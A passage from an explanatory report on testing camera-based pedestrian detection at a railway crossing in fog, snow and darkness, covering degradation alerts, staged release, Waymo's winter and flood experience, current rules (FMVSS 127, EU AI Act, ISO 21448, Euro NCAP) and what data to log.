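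**Lowering the threshold** costs nothing to install, but the extra false alarms may delay trains so often that drivers stop taking the warnings seriously.

**Refusing and handing over** means that the system stops giving answers when conditions are too poor, and someone else takes responsibility. The crossing then doesn't need staff on every day that might turn foggy, but the risk moves to the function that decides when to refuse.

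### Testing degradation detection separately

Degradation detection works only if the function detects the poor state and raises an alert in time, and the alert reaches someone who can act. If any of these steps fails, the train continues at normal speed.

A fixed camera makes it fairly easy to recognise fog. The railway could put up a black-and-white board 100 metres away and measure its contrast in every image. If the board keeps 22% of its clear-air contrast, the fog formula gives a visibility of about 200 metres. Ice on the lens would also lower the contrast, so the measurement covers the whole path from the object to the image. At night the board would need its own light, and a lit board would not show whether the camera can pick up an unlit person.

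How early the alert must come depends on the train's speed and braking. At 100 km/h, a train braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 550 metres to stop. If ten seconds pass between the loss of the view and the first braking, it travels another 280 metres. The train can therefore stop before the crossing only if the view is lost while it is at least 830 metres away, or about 30 seconds at that speed.

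A safer design lets trains pass at full speed only while the crossing keeps sending confirmation that its view is good enough. If the power or the radio link fails, the confirmation stops and trains slow down automatically. If the crossing instead sent an alert only when its view was poor, the same failure could keep the alert from getting through.

The defect that NHTSA alleges in Tesla's system lies in this function. The railway should therefore test it as a component of its own:

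1. Define "degraded" by the detector's results, not by how bad the picture looks. If recall falls below the limit at a visibility of 300 metres, every image below 300 metres counts as degraded.
2. Test in natural fog, snow and low sun, and also cover parts of the lens, spray it with water and shine a lamp into it.
3. Use different days from those on which the developers set the function's own threshold.
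4. Record whether each alert came, how long it took, and when a train actually slowed. Some of these tests should be unannounced.
5. Count the alerts in good conditions.

Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alerts, because good conditions are much more common than bad ones. A winter of 90 days has 2,160 hours. If fog fills 8% of them and the function detects 90% of the foggy hours, it raises a correct alert in about 156 hours. A false alarm rate of 2% in the other hours adds about 40 more, so about one alert hour in five is false. A rate of 10% would add about 199, more than the number of correct ones. Patchy fog could also switch the alert on and off every minute. The railway can prevent that by starting the alert when visibility falls below 300 metres and ending it only after visibility has stayed above 400 metres for ten minutes.

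The most important number is how many people the detector misses while no alert is active. Suppose 300 people cross in fog during the tests:

| | Alert active | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Detector found the person | 174 | 6 |
| Detector missed the person | 108 | 12 |

The alert was active for 94% of the people, but for only 90% of those the detector missed. If the detector and the alert failed independently, about 7 people would have been missed with no alert active, instead of the 12 in the bottom right cell. Both use the same camera, so something that makes one fail, such as a patch of fog over the far platform only, may make the other fail too. Multiplying the results of separate tests would underestimate how often both fail, so the railway also has to test them together.

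### Release by stages, and Waymo's winters

After the silent trial, the railway could let the detector warn trains on clear days while attendants remain at the crossing. If that goes well, the railway could remove the attendants on clear days, then add one condition at a time. Each step needs a criterion fixed in advance. For example, to show with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 10% of people in a condition, a test with 300 independently sampled people can include no more than about 20 misses. The plan should state which result would send the detector back a stage.

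Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the US, describes how it prepares for snow in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). It says it first studies the range of winter conditions, then designs the system for them, tests it, and finally expands service with guidelines on when its cars may operate. It tests on ordinary roads, on closed tracks and in simulation. The cars have cameras, radar and lidar, with heating and automatic cleaning to keep them clear.

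All of this is the company's own account. Waymo also claims to have driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snowy conditions, in places such as Upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and to be able to tell snow, slush, ice and normal road apart. The post doesn't give failure rates, the criteria for moving from one step to the next or the number of separate snowfalls. The mileage is useful for finding problems, but it can't establish a low crash rate. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would only rule out a rate above roughly one crash per 17,000 miles, which is one every 20 months for someone who drives 10,000 miles a year.

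Independent reports confirm that Waymo opened its snowy cities in stages. *No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026) reported in July 2026 that fully autonomous rides in Denver were weeks away, ten months after Waymo launched there. *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver* (Blyn, 2026) dates the first public rides to September 1. Waymo therefore had one winter in Denver before carrying the public without a driver, and the first winter of public service has just begun. In Detroit, it began driverless testing in October, according to *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026).

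Results in snow are not yet available. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) cites the car columnist Henry Payne, who expects the region's weather to help determine how well Waymo's system and Tesla's camera-only system perform outside the warmer places where they have mostly run. In *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026), experts consider the problems of snow solvable, but only with more training data and time.

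#### What happened in floods and storms

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which gives Waymo's own account, states that the car detected potentially impassable water and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

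The car found the water but failed in what it did next, so a test of detection alone would have counted this as a success. The railway's tests likewise have to check that the train slows after the detector finds a person or the fog function raises an alert.

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes on the same day to exclude more times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May. Restricting use is a good first response because a company can do it within hours, but it depends on forecasting where the dangerous condition will occur.

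On November 18, 2026, Waymo suspended its service across San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay during a powerful storm, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026) reports that stalled cars caused disruption in that week's heavy rain. On November 23, the company paused service again, this time ahead of forecast rain and unusually high tides.

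Waymo had written a year earlier that its system "successfully navigates rain, fog, sandstorms, and freezing temperatures". The pauses don't disprove that claim, since ordinary rain differs from a flooded street and the stalls may have had nothing to do with a camera. They do illustrate the difference between stopping before a storm and stopping during one. A car that stops mid-storm may block the road, and a storm can stop many cars at once. Pausing the service beforehand avoids that problem but also prevents some trips that would have gone well.

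### What the rules require in December 2026

No major rule yet requires a vision system to pass a set test in fog or snow. Tests in darkness are more advanced.

| Rule | Status | Darkness | Fog, rain and snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| US braking standard FMVSS 127 | Compliance from September 2029; proposed delay to 2031 | Track tests at 0.2 lux or less | Excluded from the tests |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | No set test | No set test |
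| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | No set test | No set test |
| Euro NCAP 2026 | Voluntary rating, in use since January 2026 | Track tests and makers' data | Makers' data |

#### The US braking standard

*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) sets out FMVSS 127, which requires new light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking for pedestrians as well as for other vehicles. A car has to avoid the test dummy completely. The dark tests use low beams and high beams separately, and they are demanding because their 0.2 lux limit on ambient light is a fifth of the limit in the IIHS night tests.

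The conditions around the tests are much easier. Daylight means at least 2,000 lux, the road is dry, the temperature is between 0 and 40 °C, and the sensors are clean. The standard rules out testing in precipitation or fog, or while driving roughly towards or away from a low sun. The tests also omit light levels between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, so they leave out dusk and lamp-lit streets.

The standard requires a system to continuously detect malfunctions, "including performance degradation caused solely by sensor obstructions", and show the driver a warning light. This wording clearly covers mud or ice on a sensor. It probably doesn't cover fog, because fog obstructs the view but not the sensor, and the performance requirements apply only in the clear conditions of the tests.

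The deadline for meeting the standard is uncertain. NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024 and made small changes that November. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes a legal challenge by carmakers, which the court has put on hold. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 1, 2029 to September 1, 2031. The extension is not final, despite the headline of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public still has 60 days from publication to comment. The proposal would also add procedures for checking that a system detects a malfunction and alerts the driver.

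NHTSA justifies the delay by citing preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted by Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The test results support the claim that the standard is hard to meet, but they are equally good evidence that people on dark roads need better systems, so they don't settle whether the delay is right.

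#### The EU AI Act

As adopted in 2024, Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk AI systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative for their purpose, and to take account of the setting in which the system will work. A test set without fog would be hard to defend for a foggy site. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the expected accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that affect it, which should include bad weather. None of these articles sets a number of images or a minimum recall.

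The EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products.

The Act also leaves cars and rail equipment largely to the laws of their own sectors, and the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it next revises those laws. Articles 10 and 15 might cover the crossing camera directly, depending on whether it counts as rail equipment or as a safety component for managing road traffic, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The railway would need legal advice on how the camera is classified.

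#### ISO 21448 and Euro NCAP

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera misses a pedestrian in glare. Developers following it identify the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones and keep monitoring after release. This is close to the procedure for the crossing, but the standard leaves the acceptable failure rate to the developer.

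In 2026, Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, added variations on its standard tests that it calls robustness layers. About 80% of the score for frontal and lane departure collisions comes from the standard range of tests, 10% from harder versions and 10% from the layers, according to Palao, Schram and colleagues in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*. One layer repeats daytime scenarios at 1 lux. Others cover rain, fog, dirt, ice and low sun.

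For these weather layers, carmakers must show from their own driving data that the function stays available in rain or fog, and Euro NCAP doesn't check this evidence on a track. But a detector can stay on in fog and still miss most people. The requirement might even discourage carmakers from switching a function off and warning the driver when that would be safer. Relying on carmakers' data is understandable as a first step, because it's difficult to test fog repeatably on a track. The evidence would be much more useful if Euro NCAP asked for miss rates at stated visibilities.

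### What to log

To calculate a miss rate in fog, the railway has to know how many people crossed in fog as well as how many the detector missed. It should therefore record:

- Visibility, light level, precipitation, snow on the ground and the state of the lens, every minute, whether or not anyone is crossing.
- Every box the detector produces, including those below the threshold, with its confidence. The railway can then work out what a different threshold would have done.
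- The version of the detector, its threshold and the version of the degradation function.
- Every alert and refusal, with the times at which it began, reached someone and slowed a train.
- Near misses reported by drivers and the public, and anyone found by radar but not by the camera.
- A random sample of images from every condition, including images without any boxes, for people to label.

The log has to include the sampling rate. Suppose the railway keeps every image from foggy hours but only one in 20 from clear days, sampled in short stretches of video so that each person counts once. Labellers find 30 missed people in the fog and 6 in the clear-day sample. Those 6 represent about 120 misses across all the clear days, with a 95% interval of roughly 44 to 261. The whole interval is above 30, so the model probably missed more people on clear days than in fog, despite the lower raw count.

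The railway should also keep the weather readings, counts and detector versions for several years, even if privacy rules require it to delete the images of people sooner. The AI Act will require operators of the high-risk systems it covers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but that minimum would let the railway delete January's records before the next winter begins.
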